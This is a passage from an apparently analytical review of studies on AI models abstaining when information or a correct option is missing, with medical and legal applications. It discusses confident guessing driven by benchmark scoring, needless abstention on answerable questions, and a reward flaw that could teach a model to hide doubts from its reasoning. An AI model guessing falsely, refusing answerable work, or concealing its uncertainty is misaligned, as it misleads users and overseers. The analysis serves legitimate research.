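When the models also received search results, thinking raised correct abstention by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven, so the average effect was close to zero. Search results give a model something concrete to check a question against, which may explain why the harm shrank. But the proposed explanation doesn't predict opposite effects in different families of models, so how a developer trained the model probably matters too.

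Other tests on flawed questions also found little benefit:

- Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, asked models nonsense questions and found that more reasoning did not reliably make them object more often. In several model families, it made them object less. Arena's chart of this effect shows only the models that got worse, so it can't tell us how common the effect is.
- *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. Prompts to think first helped the smallest models slightly and made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse at abstaining.

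Reasoning can also go wrong when the list contains the right answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined puzzles about what story characters believe. Reasoning models often stopped deducing and looked for ways to justify the listed options, much as s1.1 did with the ladder, and they did better when the options were removed. Without the options, the score of an ordinary version of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.557 to 0.510. So it may help to have a reasoning model work out its answer before it sees the list, but this experiment didn't include questions with the right option missing.

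### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning models notice missing information and then ignore it, as in the ladder example. They had a language model read the reasoning on questions that lacked information, mostly from mathematics, science and medicine.

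Qwen3-30B-Thinking recognized the problem in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%. It therefore recognized the problem but answered anyway in about 32% of cases, and never recognized it in 47%. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, these last two figures were about 27% and 55%. In both models, most failures to abstain were cases where the model hadn't recognized the problem, though Gu and colleagues emphasize the cases where it had, which are also common.

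Prompting the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, and to keep any answer short, raised the abstention rate to 65.8% for Qwen and 52.7% for the DeepSeek model. Training them to begin with such a check raised the rates further, to 72.4% and 88.5%. Both models wrote much less than before, so how a model uses its reasoning seems to matter more than the amount.

### Does rewarding shorter reasoning help?

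In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to stop reasoning once they notice that information is missing. They first compared models with people. The 83 participants they analyzed took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, even though they first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

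Relative to how well they answered questions, these models were also worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions. This supports AbstentionBench's main finding across six model families. The result also shows that permission to abstain isn't enough, since the prompt warned that information might be missing and told models to stop as soon as they noticed a gap.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a question and training favors those with higher scores. They scored each reply as

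*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Here *a* is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 25. If it abstains after 30 sentences, it scores about 0.92. If it abstains after 100 sentences, it scores 0.63. If it guesses after 100 sentences instead, it scores 0.13.

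This formula may have a flaw. When the reasoning never mentions missing information, the last term is zero, so a model that guesses without mentioning any doubt scores 0.5, while one that notes the missing information and then guesses scores only 0.13. Training could therefore teach a model to leave doubts out of its reasoning, but the models abstained more after training, so this can't have been the main effect.

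The new reward raised abstention by 14.7% on average, according to the abstract. The gain in the main text is 17.5 points, which may be an average over all three rewards in the study. The new reward also made reasoning 44% shorter and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. The trained models were small, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

The comparison with the other two rewards suggests that more efficient reasoning did not cause the improvement, although the title implies that it did. One of these rewarded only correct answers and correct abstentions, and the other also penalized length. In the table, reasoning length is averaged over all four models. The other columns show the three smaller models' results on AbstentionBench questions, excluding those with false premises or subjective answers.

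| Training | Reasoning length on unanswerable questions (tokens) | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| Efficiency reward | 591 | 77% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 84% | 64% |

Rewarding correctness alone raised abstention more than the efficiency reward did, but barely shortened the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from practice on unanswerable questions, with a reward for abstaining. The efficiency reward did roughly halve the length of reasoning on unanswerable questions, while preserving accuracy on the answerable ones.

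### Do larger models abstain better?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the abstention rate was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

But the results also include Tülu 3, a set of models that another group trained from Llama 3.1. The final Tülu model abstained on 51% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and on 66% with 70 billion. Size made a similar difference at both earlier stages of Tülu's training. So size sometimes helps, depending on the model family.

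Liu and colleagues found that, within two families of reasoning models, larger models abstained more often on difficult, unanswerable mathematics problems. Abstention rose from 21% to 37% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of R1 Distill Qwen, and from 47% to 54% between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. On easier word problems, both gains were only about 2 points. The smaller Qwen3 model abstained more often than the larger R1 Distill model on both sets, so model family mattered more than size in these tests.

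Larger models also seem better at noticing that a right answer is missing from a list. In Kim and Jung's mathematics test, GPT-5 nano abstained 81.1% of the time and GPT-5 88.4%. Qwen3-8B, which is probably far smaller than GPT-5, scored 89.0%, but that figure excludes the 23% of its replies that were incomplete or had no usable answer.

The newest comparisons cover few of the strongest models. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 only with reasoning, and the matched comparisons between ordinary and reasoning versions all use open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The best evidence on a more recent leading model is the comparison of GPT-6 Sol's modes on a single medical test, MetaMedQA, with one run in each mode.

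## Can models be trained to decline, and what does it cost?

Under ordinary exam scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, declining never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. They think this is one reason models guess instead of declining, since developers tune and rank them by such scores. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

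Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its rubric could rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer that contains false claims. They also reprint a chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This fits the argument, although reinforcement learning changes many things at once.

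The argument explains why models avoid "I don't know" better than why they avoid "none of the above". When "none" is listed and correct, choosing it earns the full point, so accuracy scoring doesn't discourage it. Models may avoid it because they have had little practice with it. Tam and colleagues found such an option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 2.5%. A model trained on similar exams might learn to assign "none" a low probability. If so, a new scoring rule should help most with "I don't know", and practice questions should help most with "none".

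### A scoring rule that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and scoring as follows: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

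With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. At 60%, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that contradicts its own formula. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust its caution to match. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialized tests would have little effect while other benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that accuracy can never reach 100%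 because some real questions have no answer, but models can still avoid false statements by abstaining.

Stating the rule may not be enough to change a model's behavior. Kim and Jung varied the penalty in their prompt, which made almost no difference to how often models picked a wrong option. The models may never have learned to act on such a rule, which is a reason to build the incentive into training.

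### Practice at choosing "none"

Tam and colleagues tried the practice approach on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They put questions from MMLU's training set into the same three versions they had used to test 28 models. Llama answered each version eight times, writing out its reasoning, and Tam and colleagues kept only the sets that contained both right and wrong answers.

Tam and colleagues then trained the model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate a correct response. Preference training (direct preference optimization) used pairs of responses to make the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on questions without a "none" option. They tested all three models on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they had not used in training. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

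| Test | Baseline | Supervised | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, "none" is right | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, "none" is a distractor | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, original | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, "none" is right | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, "none" is a distractor | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

(The paper's text gives 52.3% for supervised fine-tuning when "none" is right on MMLU, but that is the average of the two "none" rows.)

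Preference training doubled how often the model recognized that an MMLU question had no correct listed answer, but it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on questions that did have one. Some of that drop is the loss of an unfair advantage, because the baseline model avoided choosing "none" and so had one fewer wrong option to rule out.

The model could have improved its recall by learning to judge lists better or just by choosing "none" more often. If training had only taught it to switch to "none" on a random share of questions, raising recall from 28.5% to 57.7% would have required switching 41% of its other answers. That would also have cut its accuracy with "none" as a distractor from 64.1% to about 38%. Accuracy actually fell to 54.7%, so the model switched much more readily when the right answer was missing. It had learned some discernment, though this may amount only to choosing "none"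 when no option looks convincing.

On GPQA, the same calculation gives a different result. A blind habit that raised recall from 18.2% to 38.9% would have lowered accuracy in the distractor version from 39.0% to 29.1%, and it actually fell to 30.0%. The improvement that Tam and colleagues say generalizes to GPQA therefore looks almost entirely like the habit. However, GPQA was too hard for this model, which scored only 31.3% on the original questions, where guessing would get 25%. A model that can't find the right answer will rarely detect that it is missing.

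Tam and colleagues also report the average of the two "none" versions, which rose from 28.6% to 34.5% on GPQA. That average is a poor measure because a model that always answered "none" would score 50%.

Whether this training helps overall depends on how often the right answer is missing. On MMLU, preference training raised accuracy by 29.2 points when the right answer was missing and lowered it by 9.4 points when it was listed. The trained model would therefore get more questions right than the baseline only if more than about 24% of them had no correct option.

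### Rewarding a model for naming the gap

A bare "I don't know" isn't much use to a doctor. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to decline and identify what was missing. One example question asks for a diagnosis for a 67-year-old woman with worsening visual loss, but omits the pattern of onset, whether the loss affects central or peripheral vision, and the findings of a physical exam. The comparison models tended to assume such details and commit to one diagnosis. Abstain-R1 declined, pointed out the missing information, and noted that several causes remained plausible.

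They started with Qwen2.5 3B, a very small open model, and trained it in two stages. It first imitated about 4,600 worked examples, which a larger model had written for questions drawn mostly from AbstentionBench. It then went through reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

- On an answerable problem, 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know".
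- On an unanswerable problem, 0.3 for "I don't know", another 0.7 if the explanation named the right gap, and 0 for attempting an answer.

A second language model compared each explanation with a reference. (Replies in the required format also earned 1 point on either kind of problem, which doesn't affect the choice between answering and declining.)

Unlike Kalai and colleagues' rule, these rewards give a wrong answer to an answerable problem a higher score than "I don't know". They therefore train the model to decline flawed problems, but not to decline sound problems that are too hard for it.

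The reward favors declining mainly when the model can explain what is wrong with the problem. Let *u* be the chance that the problem is unanswerable, and suppose the model would get it right 70% of the time if it were answerable. The expected reward for attempting an answer is then 0.7(1 − *u*). If the model can name the gap, the expected reward for declining is *u* − (1 − *u*), so declining is better once *u* exceeds 0.63. If it can't name the gap, the expected reward for declining is 0.3*u* − (1 − *u*), and *u* has to exceed 0.85.

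Liang and colleagues tested the result on about 2,900 questions, taken mostly from the same datasets as the training examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declines answerable questions | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines and names the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, five solved examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
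| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, because it got more of them right than the original model. But the training also improved the model's mathematics, which hides what it lost by learning to decline. A better comparison is the version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and almost never declined one. By that comparison, learning to decline lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made the model turn down a fifth of the questions it could have answered.

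Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

Much of the improvement over the original model was also possible without training. When the prompt included five solved examples, only one of them unanswerable, Qwen2.5 3B declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. Its original 9.4% probably understates its ability. Oddly, it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, and on a separate test called SelfAware it declined 82.3% of the unanswerable questions. The required reply format may explain part of this, though Liang and colleagues don't investigate it.

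### Setting a price for abstention

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use a simpler reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and *c* for abstaining, where *c* is between 0 and 1. A model with probability *p* of being right should then answer only if *p* is above *c*. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with *c* as the confidence threshold, because subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1 for a right answer, −*c*/(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining.

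The model only has to learn which problems it tends to get wrong, so the method doesn't need labels that mark some questions as unanswerable.

Standard reinforcement learning with this reward can fail completely. When Arora and colleagues set *c* to 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem. Early in training, a model gets most problems wrong, so abstaining earns more than answering. Once it nearly always abstains, it rarely attempts a problem, so it is rarely rewarded for solving the ones it now could. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks toward zero as one kind of outcome becomes dominant.

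Their fix is to maximize a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) log P(right) + *c* log P(not wrong),

where "not wrong" includes abstaining. The logarithm of a probability drops steeply as the probability approaches zero, so training pushes hard to keep right answers from disappearing. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model tries a problem 32 times, with 1 right answer, 1 wrong answer and 30 abstentions. Under the simple reward, the right answer counts 2.5 times as much as an abstention (1 against 0.4). Under the new objective, its weight is 0.6/1 + 0.4/31, or about 0.61, and each abstention's weight is 0.4/31, or about 0.013. The right answer now counts about 47 times as much. (This leaves out a small smoothing constant that they add to the denominators.)

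The new objective softens the threshold. In an idealized case where the model can only attempt a problem or abstain, the best policy is still to attempt every problem with *p* above *c*, but the model should also attempt problems below *c* a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* at 0.4 and a 10% chance of success, it should try two times out of three. These attempts are useful practice during training, but a model can follow the objective perfectly and still make many guesses that the simple reward would rule out.

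Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 math problems, using five values of *c*. They ended each problem with a sentence indicating the value. For *c* = 0, the sentence was an instruction to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer. For *c* = 0.8, it read "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

On problems from AIME, a difficult American high school math competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time in the optimistic setting and 8.9% in the careful setting. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained in the optimistic setting, it was right 20.9% of the time there and 17.8% in the careful setting. So the careful setting raised the share of answers that were right from about a fifth to about two thirds, but left nearly three quarters of the problems unanswered.

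The model's written reasoning sometimes showed why it abstained. On a problem about marbles in an urn, it derived that two whole numbers had to multiply to 5/3, wrote that it had probably made a mistake, and abstained.

Caution can sometimes increase success. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, training with *c* = 0.5 raised the share of completed games from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safely leads to positions that are easier to finish. Diagnosis over several steps might be similar, since a doctor can order a test before committing, but a model answering a single exam question can't gather more information first.

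They also compared their method with training a model to state an accurate confidence and then rejecting answers below a cutoff. A reply that states confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, so for a given answer the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. The cutoff can be changed without retraining, but this model gave fewer right answers than their method did at the same error rate. Its accuracy on AIME peaked partway through training and then fell, while its stated confidence kept improving.

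### How wrong picks can rise while judgement improves

Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 items from CaseHOLD, a dataset of court holdings. Some of the items did not list the true holding. One version was trained on the correct answers, and the other was trained only to match the probabilities that Jev gave each option. Each run took about 90 minutes on a single graphics card. Demir then tested the untrained model and both trained versions on the same altered test as the other models. All figures except AUROC are percentages.

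| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.6 | 21.8 | 58.1 | 0.658 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8 | 31.2 | 24.6 | 0.777 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9 | 38.1 | 7.2 | 0.889 |

Training on correct answers made the model much better at ranking items by whether the true holding was missing (the last two columns), but the model also picked a wrong holding more often when the true one was missing (the wrong-pick rate). These results seem contradictory at first.

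The untrained model had a low wrong-pick rate mainly because it chose "none" on most items, including 58.1% of those that listed the true holding (its false-abstention rate). Training improved the ranking but also made the model far less likely to choose "none", which raised the wrong-pick rate.

We can check this from the numbers. Suppose a user lowered the trained model's threshold for "none" until it falsely abstained as often as the untrained model, on 58.1% of items. With an AUROC of 0.889, it would then recognize at least 81% of the missing holdings. Its wrong-pick rate would be at most 19%, compared with the untrained model's 21.8%, and probably well below that. Demir doesn't report results at other thresholds for the trained models, so we can't tell how much lower it would be.

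With the threshold unchanged, the trained model chose about 190 more wrong holdings in total than the untrained one (about 1,070 against 880), but it abstained needlessly about 1,850 fewer times. By Demir's cost measure, the trained model is better unless a wrong citation is at least about ten times as bad as a needless review.

Training Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities gave it most of Jev's strengths and weaknesses, including a similar rate of needless abstention. The same approach helped little with a small legal language model that was already nearly as accurate as Jev on the original task. Adding Jev's probabilities to its training made it abstain more often on the altered test without making it more accurate.

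Demir tested the models only on items built the same way as the training items, so the models may have learned to detect how the items were built. CaseHOLD's wrong options all resemble the true holding, so the true holding may stand out as the one option similar to all the others. A list without it would have no such option, and a model could learn to spot this without reading the court's opinion. Demir doesn't test for this, but running the trained model with the opinion removed would show how much it relies on the list alone.

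### Do the gains carry over to new subjects and new kinds of question?

Arora and colleagues trained their model only on math, where it learned to decline problems that were too hard for it. They then tested it on AbstentionBench, where it had to decline questions that no one could answer.

The model's F1 score combines the share of its abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Averaged over the 20 datasets, the score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A Qwen3 model of the same size, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, scored 0.590.

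These scores are less impressive than they look. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would score roughly 0.62, which is higher than the comparison model's score and not far below the trained model's score at its most careful. The two models were also tested differently. The trained model's prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, and a program checked for that exact phrase. For the other model, Arora and colleagues used the benchmark's own procedure, in which a language model judges the replies.

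They also don't report how the model did on AbstentionBench before training, so it's hard to tell how much the training helped. The rise from 0.472 to 0.677 shows that the instruction to be careful, which the model had learned to follow in math, also made it abstain more in other subjects. The model may have lost points for declining sound questions that were too hard for it, which its training encouraged but AbstentionBench counts as a mistake.

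Liang and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 on three sets of questions that it had not seen in training. The results vary a lot:

- On questions about well-known and obscure facts (PopQA), it declined 60.6% of the unanswerable ones, up from 35.8%, while needless abstention rose only from 8.6% to 12.0%.
- On questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, justified abstention rose from 39.7% to 45.5% and needless abstention from 35.4% to 38.9%. Most of that looks like a general increase in caution.
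- On MMLU questions, it declined 14.6% of the unanswerable ones, slightly fewer than the original model's 15.0%. The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its own table shows none.

The MMLU result matters most because MMLU is the closest to the exams in medicine and law. Together with Tam and colleagues' GPQA result, it suggests that training to abstain doesn't yet carry over well to unfamiliar exam questions. Both models were small, though, and a stronger one might do better.

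In medicine, Abstain-R1 declined 53% of the unanswerable questions in its main test and correctly identified the missing information in 47%. Before training, the model declined none of them. Needless abstention rose from 5% to 11%. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91% of the answerable medical questions correctly, compared with 43% for Abstain-R1, but declined only 14% of the unanswerable ones. This shows that even a model with little medical knowledge can learn to notice when a case is very incomplete. However, the worked examples in Abstain-R1's training included questions from MediQ, the same medical dataset, so medicine was not a new subject for it.

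Success in other subjects is also a weak guide to medicine, because a model's performance can vary widely between tests. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), models had to match questions to a shared pool of answers that was missing some of the right ones. When the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a false one 17% of the time on a reading test, 31% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a medical exam.

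Two further experiments would test transfer more directly. The first would train a stronger model with Tam and colleagues' method, using only non-medical questions, and then test it on the 68 licensing questions that a clinician checked for Bedi and colleagues, along with their original versions. If the model had learned only to choose "none" more often, it would reject correct answers. The second would give Demir's trained model lists in which the best-fitting case has been overruled or doesn't exist. A model that had learned only how CaseHOLD's lists look would probably fail this test.

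## What do the results mean for use in clinics and law offices?

In a removal test, the researcher knows whether the right answer is on the list. People in clinics and law offices sometimes work from lists too, but they don't know in advance whether a list is complete, and much of their work involves no list. The results therefore apply much better to tasks that involve choosing from a list than to tasks that don't.

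### Tasks that come with a list

Four common tasks look like multiple-choice questions, but they go wrong in different ways:

- Triage: an emergency department gives each patient one of a few urgency levels. Some level is always right, so it can't be missing from the list, but the facts needed to choose it may be.
- Diagnostic coding: a full code book has an entry for almost every condition. If software narrows it to a short list first, the right code may not survive that step.
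- Trial eligibility: for each requirement, a patient meets it, fails it, or has a record that doesn't settle the matter.
- Citation checking: one of the candidate cases supports the sentence in the brief, or none does.

The removal tests are a fairly close match for coding and citation checks. The results on missing information, where models have generally done worse, are more relevant to triage and trial eligibility. Trial requirements are also often numerical, such as a minimum level of kidney function. Du and colleagues found that Jev rivals leading models on medical tasks that are mainly text but does less well on numerical ones.

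In most conversations with a chatbot, the user doesn't list possible answers, so the model has to produce them. A patient describes a headache without listing diagnoses, and a lawyer asks for an argument without listing holdings. If the model leaves out the right answer, as happened in 18 of the 70 rheumatology cases, whoever chooses among its suggestions has no correct option.

### Early suspicions and final diagnoses

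Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested how well models produce such candidates. They ran 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first gives a differential diagnosis (the diseases that could explain the findings so far), then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and plans treatment.

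The models did best on the final diagnosis, when they had all the information. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all of them got it right more than 90% of the time. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

That 80% sounds worse than it is, because an answer failed unless it included every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. A model that independently classified each of eight candidate diseases correctly 80% of the time would get the whole list right only 17% of the time. In a regression that seems to give partial credit, accuracy on differentials was only about 21 points lower than on final diagnoses.

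The failure rate also counts a harmless extra diagnosis the same as a missing dangerous one. Only an omission can leave the next person with no correct option, and the rate doesn't show how common omissions were. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but they tested no clinicians, and an all-or-nothing score can't distinguish a list that is too short from one that is too long. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models could probably have done better.

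The summary score used by Rao and colleagues also needs careful interpretation. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided shape and measure its area, so a model with the same accuracy *a* on all five scores *a*². Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, which squares to between 0.66 and 0.81. The reported scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring therefore explains most of the extra separation between models that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of the score.

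*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, takes nearly the opposite view of differential diagnoses. It recommends using models to create and rank them, especially when a doctor is stuck, but advises against using models in emergencies or for questions about drug doses or interactions.

Both views could be right. A doctor who wants ideas benefits from a list with one good suggestion among several poor ones, but Rao and colleagues would mark that list as a failure. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* notes a similar problem with its exact-match scoring, because even a roughly correct disease category can prompt a useful referral. This suggests using a model to add to a doctor's list, and being much more careful about using one to rule diagnoses out.

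### From exam questions to published cases

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on two medical exams and on JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases. On average, the 17 models abstained least often on the real cases. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer in those cases and three wrong answers remained, GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%.

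The wording of the option mattered a lot. GPT-5.2's rate of choosing it fell to 25%, the same as random guessing, when the option read "I don't know", and to 20% when it read "I need assistance". This is a problem for clinics, because a sensible product would probably label the option something like "refer to a doctor", which is closest to the wording that models chose least.

Guo and colleagues use "humility deficit" for the gap between how often a model chooses the right answer when it is listed and how often it rejects the list when it isn't. They report that this gap generally grows with model size, but part of the growth occurs because a model that scores low on both tasks can't have a large gap. A tiny model that guesses among four options scores about 25% on both and has no deficit, while a model that scores 90% and 50% has a deficit of 40 points and is better at both, so a buyer should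 look at the two rates separately.

Exam results can still predict some of a model's behavior in practice. A model that accepts wrong answers on easy lists will probably accept them on hard ones, and a prompt that makes a model abstain less in a test will probably do the same in a product. But exam results don't predict how often a model will notice that the correct answer is missing. GPT-6 Sol noticed this for most such questions on an exam and in none of the rheumatology cases.

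The results also can't predict how many injuries a 30% wrong-pick rate would cause, because the removal tests, like the study by Rao and colleagues, score answers to written cases and don't follow patients. A randomized study by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2026) came closer to real use by examining models as medical assistants for the general public. According to misaligned bits' *Bad For Your Health*, it concluded that none of the models tested was ready for direct patient care. To link exam failures to harm, researchers would need to record a model's wrong-pick rate and then what happened to patients whose doctors relied on that model.

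### What a wrong answer costs

Even without data on harm, a buyer can compare systems by assuming that one kind of error is worse than another. Demir's measure does this by counting each wrong citation as *k* unnecessary reviews. He also used it to evaluate pairs of models. In his "agreement gate", the system accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider, a much cheaper decision model, gives the same answer, and sends everything else to a person. The table shows results per 100 items from his altered CaseHOLD test, in which about 31% of items lack the true holding.

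| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Cost if *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Cost if *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |

The gate avoids 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is better when *k* is above about 1.08 (9.7/9.0). Almost any lawyer would rather look up a case unnecessarily than cite the wrong one, so the gate is clearly the better choice on this test. It adds only about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

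The errors fell by half, but two independent checks should have cut them further. When Gemini chose a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same one about half the time. The same distractors probably mislead both models, so their agreement is only moderate evidence that an answer is right.

The gate also creates more work than these figures show, because they leave out justified reviews. When items that lack the true holding are included, Gemini alone flags about 22 of every 100 items, and the gate flags between 35 and 44. A firm would have to plan for all the flagged items.

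Demir also tried other combinations. If *k* is 5, then for every pair of models he tested, some combination of the two beats either model alone. If *k* is 10, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half of all items to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2% or less.

No single value of *k* fits all of medicine, because wrongly accepting "indigestion" as the diagnosis is far worse when the patient is having a heart attack than when the patient has a mild stomach infection. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group of conditions, but it would need enough test cases in each group to do this well.

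### How often the right answer is missing

The comparison also depends on how many items have no correct listed answer. Demir chose 31% for his test, and nothing suggests that real citation checks have the same share.

His table gives enough information to work out the results for other shares. When the true holding is missing, Jev picks a wrong one 30.1% of the time and Gemini 37.8%. When it is listed, Jev still picks a wrong one about 12.6% of the time and Gemini about 10.0%. (These last two figures come from subtracting each model's correct answers and abstentions from the total.) If 5% of 1,000 items lack the true holding, Jev's expected number of wrong picks is

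50 × 0.301 + 950 × 0.126 ≈ 135.

The same calculation gives 114 for Gemini. The calculation assumes that each model responds to each kind of item as before, which is reasonable because it receives one item at a time.

| Per 1,000 items | Jev | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 31% lack the true holding: wrong picks | 181 | 187 |
| 31% lack the true holding: unnecessary reviews | 180 | 29 |
| 5% lack the true holding: wrong picks | 135 | 114 |
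| 5% lack the true holding: unnecessary reviews | 249 | 40 |

When 31% of items lack the true holding, Jev makes slightly fewer wrong picks than Gemini, but a firm would have to set *k* at roughly 25 to prefer it. The two make equally many wrong picks when the share is about a quarter. At 5%, Gemini is better on both counts, so no value of *k* favors Jev. Jev's apparent main advantage, its low wrong-pick rate, is therefore worth little to a firm whose searches usually find the right case.

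The case for the agreement gate also weakens at 5%. Unnecessary reviews happen only when the true holding is listed, so the extra ones rise from 9.7 to about 13.4 per 100 items. The number of wrong citations avoided depends on how many of the original 9.0 came from items with the true holding listed and how many from items without it, which Demir doesn't report. Depending on that split, the break-even *k* could be between about 1.4 and 9. The gate might still be an easy choice, or it might make sense only for firms that consider a wrong citation several times worse than a lookup.

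No one seems to have measured either *k* or this share in practice. The share would be easier to measure. A firm could take 200 past citation checks at random and have a lawyer record how often the right authority was missing from the candidates. If it was missing in 10 of them, the true share would probably be between about 2% and 9%, a range narrow enough to rule out 25%. The rheumatology lists lacked the accepted diagnosis in 26% of cases, but researchers had chosen those cases for their difficulty.

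### Wrong citations that reached a court

Uncaught AI errors have reached the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

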